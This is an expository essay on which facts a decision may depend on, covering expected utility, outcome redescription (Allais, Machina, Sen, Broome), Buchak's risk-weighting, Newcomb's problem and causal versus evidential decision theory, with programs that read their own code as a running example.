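# Which facts may a decision depend on? The agent's own algorithm, counterfactual dependence, and the limits set by preference

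## The question and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program. Most of the theory deals with uncertainty about the outside world, such as whether it will rain. A smaller and more disputed part deals with facts about the agent itself. May an agent base a decision on how its own mind works, on what someone else has already worked out about its choice, or on what it would have done in a situation that never came up?

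Suppose a computer program has to choose between two options and can read its own source code, the written instructions that make it up. Yesterday, a second program used a copy of that code to predict the first program's choice, then set the prizes based on that prediction. The first program has all this information. Nothing it does today can change what the second program did yesterday, but its choice will almost certainly match the prediction because both come from the same code. Should the first program take this match into account? And if it has preferences about how it reaches its decisions, as well as about what it gets from them, should those count too?

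### Acts, states, outcomes and utility

Decision theorists usually break a decision into acts, states and outcomes. Acts are what the agent can do, states are the ways the world might be that are outside its control, and an outcome is what a given act leads to in a given state. *Decision Theory FAQ*, a 2013 introduction co-written by crazy88, uses fire insurance as an example. The owner of a $100,000 house can insure it for $100. Two acts (insure or don't) and two states (fire or no fire) make four outcomes. The best is an intact house with no premium paid, and the worst is no house and no compensation. If the owner counts only money, the policy is worth buying when the chance of a fire is above one in a thousand.

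But money is a poor measure of what people want. The same introduction compares a sure $1 million with an even chance of $3 million or nothing. The gamble is worth $1.5 million on average, but many people would still take the sure million. Decision theorists therefore use utility, a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. Somebody with no savings might assign a utility of 0 to getting nothing, 1,000 to $1 million and 1,500 to $3 million. The gamble then has an average utility of 750, which is less than the 1,000 for the sure million.

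That average, with each outcome weighted by its probability, is the act's expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ if A) × U(A and Sᵢ)

Here A is the act, the Sᵢ are the possible states, P is probability and U is utility. The orthodox rule is to prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out this rule at length.

An outcome has to describe everything in a possible result that matters to the agent, and it can leave out the rest. The encyclopedia's example is a shopper deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. If she enjoys lemonade more in the heat, "I drink lemonade" is too coarse to be an outcome, and she should evaluate "I drink lemonade in hot weather" instead. If she also cares who she drinks it with, the outcome has to include that too.

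An agent's preference for something is instrumental if the agent wants it only as a means to something else, and terminal if the agent wants it for its own sake. For most people, the preference for money is instrumental and the preference for not being in pain is mostly terminal.

### Treating an agent as an algorithm

An algorithm is a fixed procedure that turns inputs into outputs. When we treat an agent as an algorithm, we suppose that its choice is the output of such a procedure, with the agent's information as the input. This is close to literally true of a program, but for people it is an idealisation, and perhaps a crude one.

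The supposition makes ordinary talk about options harder to understand. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of artificial agents. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), they describe a deterministic program in a deterministic world, which will select exactly one action. Which other actions "could" it have taken, and what would have happened if it had? A person making a choice rarely has to face these questions, because she doesn't know in detail how her brain will make it. A program that can read its own source code might have to face them.

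One algorithm can also run in several places. Two pocket calculators that multiply 7 by 8 get the same answer without any signal passing between them. If a program's choice is the output of a procedure, anyone else who runs that procedure on the same input gets the same choice.

Finally, the program is part of the world it is reasoning about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a man playing a video game, who is outside the game and affects it only through the controller, with an agent who lives inside her environment. The player can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and look for the best input. The agent's action is itself a fact about her environment, so she has no such function to try different inputs on.

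An agent-dependent consideration is a fact about the deciding agent (its program, its choice, or what depends on them) that bears on what the agent should do.

### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known decision that depends on a fact of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In the problem, a being has predicted many people's choices and, so far as anyone knows, has never been wrong about yours. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The being put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

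| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The program that reads its own code faces this problem if the second program fills the boxes. In either column, taking two boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, which is why decision theorists say that two-boxing "dominates". But nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1,000,000, and nearly everyone who takes two leaves with $1,000.

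Dominance arguments are safe only where the state doesn't depend on the act, a condition the insurance buyer doesn't have to worry about. crazy88 gives the case of a man wondering whether to steal a coat. Whether or not the police are going to charge him, he is better off with the coat than without it, so theft dominates. The argument fails because stealing the coat makes the charge more likely. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser can't alter the prediction, but the prediction is still related to the choice. The dispute is largely about whether the prediction depends on the choice in the sense that matters.

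The prisoner's dilemma raises the same difficulty without any uncanny predictor. Two players, kept apart, each choose to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs Soares and Fallenstein use, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the twin version, both players are the same deterministic program, and each has been told so. Suppose one of them assumes that the other will cooperate with some fixed probability p, whatever it does itself. Its expected payoff is then 2p if it cooperates and 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, if it defects, so defecting is better by 1 at every value of p. The flaw is the assumption that p stays fixed. Two identical programs with identical inputs can't choose differently, so they either both cooperate and get 2 each or both defect and get 1 each. Soares and Fallenstein conclude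 that the program should cooperate, but many philosophers hold that it should defect even against a perfect copy.

David Lewis was one of them, and he also showed how close the two puzzles are. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) rewrites the dilemma with Newcomb's sums. Each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other doesn't take his thousand. The other prisoner's choice takes the place of the prediction, though it needn't come first or be thought of as a prediction. It matters only that nothing a prisoner does now affects whether he gets his million. Lewis thought the best way to predict a choice would be to build a replica of the chooser, possibly as a pattern of bits in a computer, and watch what it does. Even a poor replica would do, because with these sums a process that is right a little over half the time is enough to produce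 the disagreement. A program that runs another program's source code to see what it will choose is a very clear example of prediction by replica.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Two theories have dominated the argument since. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act one would be most glad to learn one had performed.

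EDT and CDT interpret the "if" in the formula for expected utility differently. In EDT, P(S if A) is the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A), which is how likely the state is given that the agent performs the act. In CDT, it measures what the act would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between efficacy and auspiciousness. Taking one box is auspicious because it is a sign that the million is there, but it does not cause the million to be there. So followers of CDT take both boxes and defect against their twins, while followers of EDT take one box and cooperate.

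Neither reading of "if" is right according to a newer family of theories. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives their common principle as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." On that principle, the twin programs have one output that appears in two places, rather than two separate choices that happen to match.

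### Evidence, dependence and preference

An agent can use a fact about itself in three quite different ways, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A program can use a fact about its own algorithm as evidence about the world. Suppose it looks through its code and finds a routine for correcting satellite clocks. The routine is a clue about where the program is running, and ignoring it would be foolish. Nobody in the debate objects to this kind of inference, which is like a patient drawing conclusions from his own symptoms.

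The fact can also be part of how results depend on the choice. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat, where some actions need more computation than others. If the longer calculation would burn out the processor, an accurate account of each action's consequences has to include the agent's inner workings. This dependence is causal, so causal theorists should have no objection to it. The difficulty arises with the twin programs, where the supposed dependence runs through their shared algorithm and neither program causally affects the other.

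The agent may also care about the fact itself. A car dealer may refuse to lie to a customer because of an instrumental preference, since liars get caught and lose business. She may also have a terminal preference against being someone who lies, even if no one ever finds out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the formal apparatus allows an outcome to include the fact that an act was a lie, or that this agent told the lie and not somebody else. A program could likewise have a terminal preference for reaching its answers by reasoning instead of looking them up in a table. For that program, reasoning to a correct answer and looking up the same answer are different outcomes.

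An objection to one of these uses does not necessarily apply to the others. If an agent that follows CDT reads its own code and learns that it will take both boxes, it can properly infer that the opaque box is probably empty. This uses the fact as evidence. Causal theorists deny that the box would have been full if the program had chosen differently, which is a claim about dependence. Neither the inference nor the denial affects whether the program may care what kind of program it is. Similarly, finding it absurd to care about one's own code for its own sake is no reason to ignore an overheating processor.

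### The claim that preference is the only limit

The most permissive answer to the opening question is that only the agent's preferences limit which facts its decision may depend on. The decision may depend on any fact about the agent that makes a difference, directly or through its results, to something the agent wants. A fact of any kind is excluded only if the agent is indifferent to it.

This claim is attractive but incomplete, because an agent's preferences determine which results it values, not which results depend on which act. Two agents who want only money can still choose differently in Newcomb's problem because they disagree about what depends on the choice. The claim therefore also needs an account of dependence.

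One rival to this idea is that rationality forbids some preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry behind this view, that a theory which lets anything count as part of an outcome rules nothing out. A man who will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to swap C back for A looks irrational, since he has paid to end up where he began. But if he may count "A when the alternative was C" as a different outcome from "A when the alternative was B", the inconsistency disappears, and the same method would remove any other. Some philosophers respond by limiting the differences between outcomes that an agent can reasonably care about. Others accept the result and use expected utility to describe an agent's beliefs and desires, not to judge whether the agent is rational.

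Another rival view is that the limit is mathematical: the formal theory may be unable to represent some preferences, whether or not they are reasonable. The version that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 requires an agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. Suppose one outcome is "I got the million and nobody had predicted my choice". Savage's theory then requires an act that yields this outcome even in the state where somebody *had* predicted the choice, and there is no such act. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided this requirement in 1965 by treating acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, so the obstacle may be specific to Savage's formalism and not a problem for decision theory in general. But Jeffrey's approach doesn't remove every difficulty of this kind. Schwarz points out that some arguments for expected utility need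 the same outcome to occur at several points in a sequence of choices, which may be impossible if the things an agent cares about already narrow down which choices it has made.

The last rival view is that some self-knowledge makes deliberation fail. If the program becomes certain from its code that it will take both boxes, the probability that it takes one box is zero. Probabilities conditional on a zero-probability event are undefined, so EDT can't evaluate one-boxing. Deliberation by proof can fail too. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note by searching for proofs about what each choice would yield. It can take the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would yield nothing. The proof is valid because the program does not in fact take the $10, and anything follows from a false assumption. Restricting the program's preferences wouldn't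 help here, because they already concern only money.

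## 1944 to 1997: may an outcome include how it came about?

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent can count as maximising expected utility without thinking in numbers, as long as its preferences between lotteries meet four conditions. A lottery here is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries. Its preferences must be transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. No outcome may be so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. The fourth condition, independence, is the controversial one. An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does.

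The proof also gives a way to measure utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

The theorem takes a list of outcomes as given, so it doesn't settle whether "Bangkok" and "Bangkok, when I could have gone to Cardiff" are one outcome or two. Savage's theory of 1954 replaces the given probabilities with the agent's own beliefs about states, but leaves the same question open. The answer matters because how finely we divide outcomes can determine whether an agent breaks the independence condition.

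### Independence and the Allais paradox

Independence requires that if an agent finds lottery B at least as good as lottery A, it also finds "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as good as "A with probability p, otherwise C", for any third lottery C and any probability p. Both mixtures contain the same chance of C, so C shouldn't affect the comparison. Savage's sure-thing principle is closely related. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, the agent can ignore those states when comparing them.

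The French economist Maurice Allais published a counterexample in 1953. His sums were in francs, but the dollar amounts below come from the philosopher Lara Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs*. The payoffs depend on a draw from 100 numbered tickets. The agent chooses first between A and B, and then, in a separate problem, between C and D.

| | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
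| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | $0 | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $5 million | $0 | $0 |

Many people choose A and D. They choose A because it guarantees a million and they don't want to risk ending up with nothing. In the second problem they will probably get nothing anyway, so they accept a slightly lower chance of winning for a much larger prize. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Without the last column, the two problems are identical, so anyone who obeys the sure-thing principle and prefers A to B must also prefer C to D.

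No choice of utilities can rescue the pattern. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B requires

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) + 0.89 u(1), and therefore 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring D to C requires

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), and therefore 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

These contradict each other whatever the numbers are, so pointing out that a fifth million is worth less than the first doesn't resolve the contradiction.

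The contradiction depends on using the same u(0) throughout. Suppose the agent counts "nothing, when I could have had a million for certain" as a separate outcome, which can occur only under B. Let the utilities be 0 for ordinary nothing, 100 for a million, 130 for five million and −300 for the new outcome. Then A is worth 100 and B is worth 13 − 3 + 89 = 99, while C is worth 11 and D is worth 13, so an agent who picks A and D maximises expected utility. But with these figures, A beats B only if the new outcome is worth less than −200, so she must value it more than twice as far below ordinary nothing as the million is above it.

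Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a case designed to rule out regret as the reason why winning nothing is so much worse in the first problem than in the second. A woman near the end of her life makes both choices, the draw takes place after her death, and the money goes to her children, who never hear about the lottery. Nobody will feel regret, yet she may still prefer the certain million in the first problem and the gamble in the second. Schwarz suggests that she cares about whether she took an avoidable risk, which is a fact about how the result came about and doesn't depend on what anyone feels.

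Baccelli and Mongin (2021) raise a more technical objection in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* They replace the word "regret" with an actual theory of regret. The standard theories compare, ticket by ticket, what the agent got with what she would have got from the other option. On ticket 11 she has passed up a million in both problems, so her regret is the same in both and the theories don't predict A and D. Theories of disappointment do better because they compare what the agent got with the expected payoff of her own gamble, which is $1.39 million for B and only half a million for D. But the value of ticket 11 then depends on what the other tickets pay, which the sure-thing principle rules out.

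I think this objection damages the claim that ordinary regret explains the paradox and leaves the principle intact. It does less damage to the case of the dying parent, who cares that a certain million was on offer. Baccelli and Mongin would still object that her case saves the principle only trivially. Once getting nothing when a certain million was on offer counts as a different outcome from getting nothing when it wasn't, the principle no longer applies to her pair of choices, so it neither forbids nor explains them.

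### A coin toss and a slice of cake

The economist Mark Machina (1989) gave an example that doesn't involve regret or risk. It develops a difficulty about fairness in social choices that Peter Diamond had raised in 1967. A mother has one treat, which she can give to her daughter Abbie or her son Ben, or she can toss a fair coin to choose between them. She would rather toss the coin than simply give the treat to either child.

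If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", her preference for an even chance breaks the independence condition. Suppose she likes Ben's getting the treat at least as much as Abbie's. Under independence, that ranking holds when each outcome is mixed with an even chance of Ben's getting it, so an even chance between the children is no better than Ben's getting the treat for certain. The expected utility of the even chance is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, so it can't exceed the larger one.

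Few people would call the mother irrational, and the obvious fix is to say that she cares about how the child came to have the treat. "Abbie gets it because the coin landed heads" and "Abbie gets it because I picked her" are then different outcomes, and she prefers the first. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a case in which the mother tosses the coin for fun even when she has already decided. The coin may then land heads and Abbie may get the treat in either case, and the only difference is whether the toss decided who got it.

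The economist Amartya Sen (1993) gave examples that involve no chance. A polite guest choosing from three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one. If the largest slice is missing, he takes the smaller of the remaining two, not the slice he chose before. He appears to violate the basic condition that someone who chooses an option from a larger menu should also choose it from a smaller menu that contains it. If he violates this condition, we can't describe him as picking the best option from a fixed ranking.

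In Sen's other example, an acquaintance invites someone to tea and she accepts. If he had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, she would have stayed at home.

The guest cares about not taking the largest piece, and the menu determines which piece that is. He learns nothing new about cake from the missing slice, but the woman learns something about her host from the second invitation. Her preferences may concern only the sort of house she has tea in. One can treat her original choice as a choice under uncertainty, since "tea" might mean tea in a respectable house or tea in a house with cocaine, and the second invitation removes that uncertainty. Baccelli and Mongin discuss theories by the economist Walter Bossert and others that make both treatments precise. They find these theories more satisfactory than the repairs of the Allais paradox, although here too the condition is preserved only because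 it no longer applies.

Sen himself did not want to save the condition. He used the examples to argue that we cannot judge whether somebody is rational by a purely formal test of their choices, because we also have to know what they are trying to do.

### Does free redescription leave the theory empty?

Almost since the counterexamples appeared, critics have worried that the theory rules nothing out if outcomes can be redescribed freely. The statistician Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that with such redescription "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without constraints on how outcomes are interpreted, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

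The philosopher John Broome turned the complaint into an argument about rationality. In *Weighing Goods* (1991) he describes Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular. But Maurice explains that there are two ways of staying at home, because turning down the mountain trip is cowardly and turning down Rome is harmless. If we count these as two outcomes, his preferences form an ordinary ranking with "home, having refused the mountain" at the bottom.

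Maurice's explanation is quite good, but somebody else could give a silly one with the same structure, and Broome wanted a principle that would tell them apart. He proposed that we distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may then split "staying at home" if avoiding cowardice is a reason to prefer one version, but not otherwise. Broome also considered letting people split outcomes as they like while requiring them to be indifferent wherever there is no good reason for a preference. On either proposal, some preferences are irrational even if they are consistent with all of the agent's others.

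Humeans, who follow David Hume in denying that reason can condemn a preference in that way, answer that we should distinguish outcomes wherever the agent actually prefers one to the other. James Dreier, who defended a version of this view in 1996, pointed out that a good reason for a preference may not be this agent's reason, and he proposed finding out by asking the agent. If Maurice has never thought about cowardice, his preferences really are circular, even though someone could sensibly care about it.

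The Humean answer is the claim that preference is the only limit, applied to outcomes. Whether it is empty depends on what a preference is. Some economists treat preferences as just patterns of choice. If they are right, a theorist can always invent a preference that fits the choices, and Tversky's complaint is correct. If preferences are states of mind that explain choices, we can have evidence about them besides the choices themselves. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of players at the world chess championship. A desire to lose would explain any blunder, but we have excellent grounds for thinking that the players want to win.

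This evidence is sometimes hard to get. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that someone facing Allais's lotteries could say whether she divides up the outcomes as the theorist's table does. She may know that she would regret choosing B without knowing where the regret belongs in the table. They still think the Humean principle is more defensible than Broome's, because it depends on what this agent prefers and so escapes Dreier's objection. They also find the word "rational" in Broome's principle ambiguous. It may mean only that the agent's choices fit her preferences, or it may mean that the preferences themselves are justified, which requires first working out when politeness, say, is appropriate. I find the Humean answer more convincing for a theory meant to cover every kind of agent, although it leaves much of the question to the study of what agents want rather than to decision theory. Fallenstein's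 *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012) later extended the Humean answer to preferences about the algorithms that an AI uses.

The theory can't accommodate every preference. An exercise in the same textbook imagines a person whose strongest desire is *not* to maximise expected utility. Her only other desire is to avoid pain, and she is wondering whether to bang her head against a wall. Suppose the stronger desire has a weight of 10 and the weaker a weight of 1. If refraining maximises expected utility, it satisfies only the weaker desire and is worth 1, but banging her head is then worth 10. If banging her head maximises expected utility, it satisfies neither desire and is worth 0, but refraining is then worth 11. Both assumptions contradict themselves. The acts can't tie either, because both would then maximise expected utility and refraining would be worth more, since it avoids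 pain. The rule gives her no answer because the value of each act depends on whether it maximises expected utility, which in turn depends on the values of both acts. The problem is this circularity, not that her preference is wicked or unreasonable.

### Outcomes that some acts can't produce

A more common difficulty affects ordinary preferences. Savage required preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, which Broome called the rectangular field assumption because it fills in every cell of the table. This implies that for every outcome, some act produces it in all states.

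This is already awkward in Savage's own example, which *Context-Dependent Utilities* reproduces. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and is about to add a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl gives him a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and loses him the other five if it is rotten. Savage's theory requires an act that yields the six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten.

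We can't avoid such oddities by describing outcomes more vaguely, because Savage also requires the value of an outcome to be the same in every state. The description therefore has to include anything that could make the outcome better or worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an internal tension, because the more detail an outcome contains, the fewer states it could occur in.

The conflict is unavoidable when outcomes include forgone alternatives. Suppose the agent in the Allais paradox distinguishes getting nothing when she could have had a million for certain from getting nothing when no certain million was on offer. Savage requires her to have a preference about an act that gives the first outcome on ticket 11 and the second on ticket 12. But what was on offer doesn't depend on which ticket comes up, so no act could have both results.

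Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory has the same problem. To measure how much the mother values "Abbie gets the treat because I picked her", we would have to offer her a lottery between that outcome and "Ben gets the treat because I picked him". The lottery would decide by chance who gets the treat, but in both outcomes she picked the child herself, so the lottery is contradictory and she can't be expected to have a view about it.

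This doesn't make the mother's preference irrational, but it means she can't use von Neumann's method to measure her utilities, or the theorem as a reason to maximise their expected value. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, suggests a way to recover part of that reason. Suppose an agent wants only money, so that the required lotteries all make sense for it. If the standard arguments show that this agent should maximise expected utility, they rule out any general rule on which it should do something else. Maximising expected utility is then plausibly the simplest remaining rule for everybody, including the mother. Schwarz presents this as a sketch, and the last step relies on simplicity rather than proof.

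Savage's assumption can also be weakened. In 2018, Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu recovered essentially Savage's theorem using only two acts that each have the same outcome in every state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*. Dreier thought that preferences about impossible acts were less of a problem than they seem.

Jeffrey's theory avoids the requirement because the agent ranks only propositions to which it gives some probability above zero. The value of a proposition p is the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if p is true:

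Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

Here the pᵢ are the ways p could be true, exactly one of which must hold if p does. For the mother, one such p is "I pick one of the children myself", which is true if she picks Abbie or if she picks Ben. Its value lies between the values of those two possibilities, depending on how likely she thinks each is. She can evaluate this proposition instead of the impossible lottery, which would be a coin toss that picks a child without being a coin toss. The proposition is consistent as long as its parts are.

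The drawback of Jeffrey's framework is that preferences reveal less about the agent. Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that preferences meeting Jeffrey's conditions fit at least one pair of probability and desirability functions, and usually more than one. Two of the probability functions may even differ on which of two propositions is more likely. This is a serious defect for anyone who thinks beliefs and desires are only summaries of preferences, but the philosopher James Joyce considers it realistic. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson later used Jeffrey's framework to build their theory of preferences about what might have been.

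### Caring about the whole gamble

All these repairs put whatever the agent cares about into the outcomes. Buchak thinks this misdescribes many people who avoid risk. She compares Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, with Bob, who would enjoy a second $50 as much as the first. Both prefer $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The orthodox theory has to attribute both preferences to the second $50 being worth less to them than the first. That is true of Alice, but Bob just prefers a guaranteed $50 to a gamble that might leave him with nothing.

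The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that the orthodox explanation also has absurd consequences. Suppose a person will refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she is. If diminishing utility is the reason, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all.

Buchak's alternative is to let agents respond to features of the gamble as a whole, such as the worst it could pay or how widely its payoffs are spread. Consider a gamble that pays x₂ with probability p and otherwise pays x₁, which is no better. Its expected utility is the utility of the worse result plus the possible gain multiplied by p. Buchak replaces p with r(p), where r is a function that represents how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better:

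value = u(x₁) + r(p) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

For a cautious agent, r(p) is smaller than p. If r(p) = p², an even chance of gaining $100 gets a weight of only a quarter, so Bob values it at $25 and takes the $50 instead, even though every dollar is worth the same to him.

The same function accounts for the Allais choices without splitting any outcome, so getting nothing is the same outcome in every gamble. The utilities are still 0, 100 and 130. A is worth 100. B offers a 99% chance of at least a million and a 10% chance of five million, so it is worth 0.99² × 100 + 0.10² × 30, or about 98.3. C is worth 0.11² × 100 = 1.21 and D is worth 0.10² × 130 = 1.3. The agent therefore prefers A to B and D to C.

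Buchak's theory violates independence, and she concludes that rationality doesn't require it. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Risk and Rationality*, a given chance of winning a million contributes the same amount to every gamble in the orthodox theory, while in hers the contribution depends on what else the gamble contains. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* takes the opposite side and treats "I ran an avoidable risk" as one more thing the agent may dislike.

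The disagreement is about whether avoiding risk is one of Bob's goals or part of how he pursues his goals. If Buchak is right, two agents could agree on the probability and value of every outcome and still rationally choose different gambles. An agent's decision may then depend on something other than what it wants from the results of its choices.

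## 1969 to the 1990s: Newcomb's problem and beliefs about one's own choice

Newcomb's problem raised a dispute about what depends on an agent's choice. In the Allais paradox, everybody agrees that choosing one lottery over another doesn't affect which ticket comes up, so the only argument is about how to value the results.

Nozick presented the problem as a clash between dominance and expected utility as Jeffrey calculated it, from conditional probabilities. The two principles had seemed compatible. Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that "these people seem to divide almost evenly on the problem" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*). The same article reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

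### What each theory computes

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use, and let each dollar be worth one unit of utility. A follower of EDT asks how likely the million is given each choice:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

One-boxing has a much higher expected value than two-boxing, and its expected value would still be higher if the predictor were right only 50.1% of the time (the two values are equal at 50.05%).

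A follower of CDT starts with her credence, or degree of belief, that the million is already in the box. Call it q. Nothing she does now can change what is in the box, so she uses the same q for both acts:

One box: q × 1,000,000

Two boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever q is. She may have noticed that she is the sort of person who takes both, and so be nearly certain that the box is empty, but that lowers the value of each option by the same amount.

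The outcome table can make this look like an accident of labelling. The predictions could instead go under the headings "right" and "wrong":

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither act dominates. If the chooser gives "right" a fixed probability of 99%, the expected values are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, this time without any conditional probabilities. The causal theorist answers that whether the prediction is right depends on the choice. If the million is in the box, taking one box would make the prediction right and taking both would make it wrong. So if q is the probability that the million is there, the prediction has probability q of being right if she takes one box and 1 − q if she takes both. Two-boxing then has the same $1,000 advantage in the new table as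 in the old one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A causal theorist therefore needs a principled way to tell which facts the choice does not affect.

### What would happen if I did it

Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of a state given the act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to perform the act, the state would obtain." He did so in a letter to Lewis dated 21 May 1972, soon after he came across Nozick's puzzle (Stalnaker 1980, *Letter to David Lewis*). Where an act is merely a sign of something good, he wrote, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for performing it. Somebody who has just taken both boxes should bet that the million isn't there. In Stalnaker's view she has no cause for regret, because choosing differently would have changed the fair odds on that bet but not the contents of the boxes.

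His letter also describes a man deciding whether to smoke, who thinks two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer equally likely. Either smoking causes cancer, or a genetic disposition that inclines people to smoke tends to occur with another that gives them cancer. Suppose 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get cancer. If the man uses conditional probabilities, he counts the full difference of 15 percentage points against smoking, whereas with Stalnaker's method he counts only 7.5, because there is only an even chance that smoking makes any difference. The method gives partial weight to a correlation that may or may not be causal, which is an advantage over simply telling people to ignore correlations.

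Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978 and made it public. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, gives their formula as

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ Sᵢ) × D(Sᵢ)

where A □→ S means "if I did A, S would be the case" and D is the desirability of the result. They called this quantity utility, and called the one that uses conditional probabilities "value", meaning an act's value as news. A state is causally independent of a choice between A and B, by their definition, if it would obtain under A exactly when it would obtain under B. The million passes that test, provided we read the conditional in the right way.

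That proviso matters because ordinary English allows another reading. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep. It seems true that if he had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. This is a backtracking conditional, which changes the past to fit the supposed act. On such a reading, "if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" is also true, and the formula favours one box. Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that they don't mean conditionals of this kind, and there is a good reason to exclude at least some of them. A sensible woman at the edge of a cliff would jump only if she had a parachute, but she should not reason that if she jumped, she would have one. The stipulation is still an extra assumption, and it accounts for most of the disagreement between the two sides.

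### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Conditionals about chancy events cause a further problem. If nobody tosses a coin, there may be no fact about whether it would have landed heads, and then the probabilities in Gibbard and Harper's formula needn't add up to one. Brian Skyrms avoided the problem by separating the factors an agent can influence from those she can't, and Lewis avoided it in 1981 by using what he called dependency hypotheses. Armendt counts four versions of causal decision theory from these years, including one by Howard Sobel, and considers them very similar in spirit.

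A dependency hypothesis is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She can't tell which hypothesis is true, so she gives each one a credence and takes the weighted sum:

EU(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ and A)

Newcomb's problem has two serious candidates. According to K₁, the million is in the box whatever she does, and according to K₂, it is missing whatever she does. Their probabilities are q and 1 − q, so the sum is the same as before.

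Now suppose she suspects that a trapdoor will drop the million out of the box if she reaches for both. Under this third hypothesis, K₃, the million depends causally on her choice. Two-boxing gains $1,000 under K₁ and K₂ but loses $999,000 under K₃, so if her credence in K₃ is w, the expected advantage of two-boxing is $1,000 − $1,000,000w. If w is more than one in a thousand, a follower of CDT takes one box. Without the suspicion of a trapdoor, she takes both, even if the predictor is right 99% of the time.

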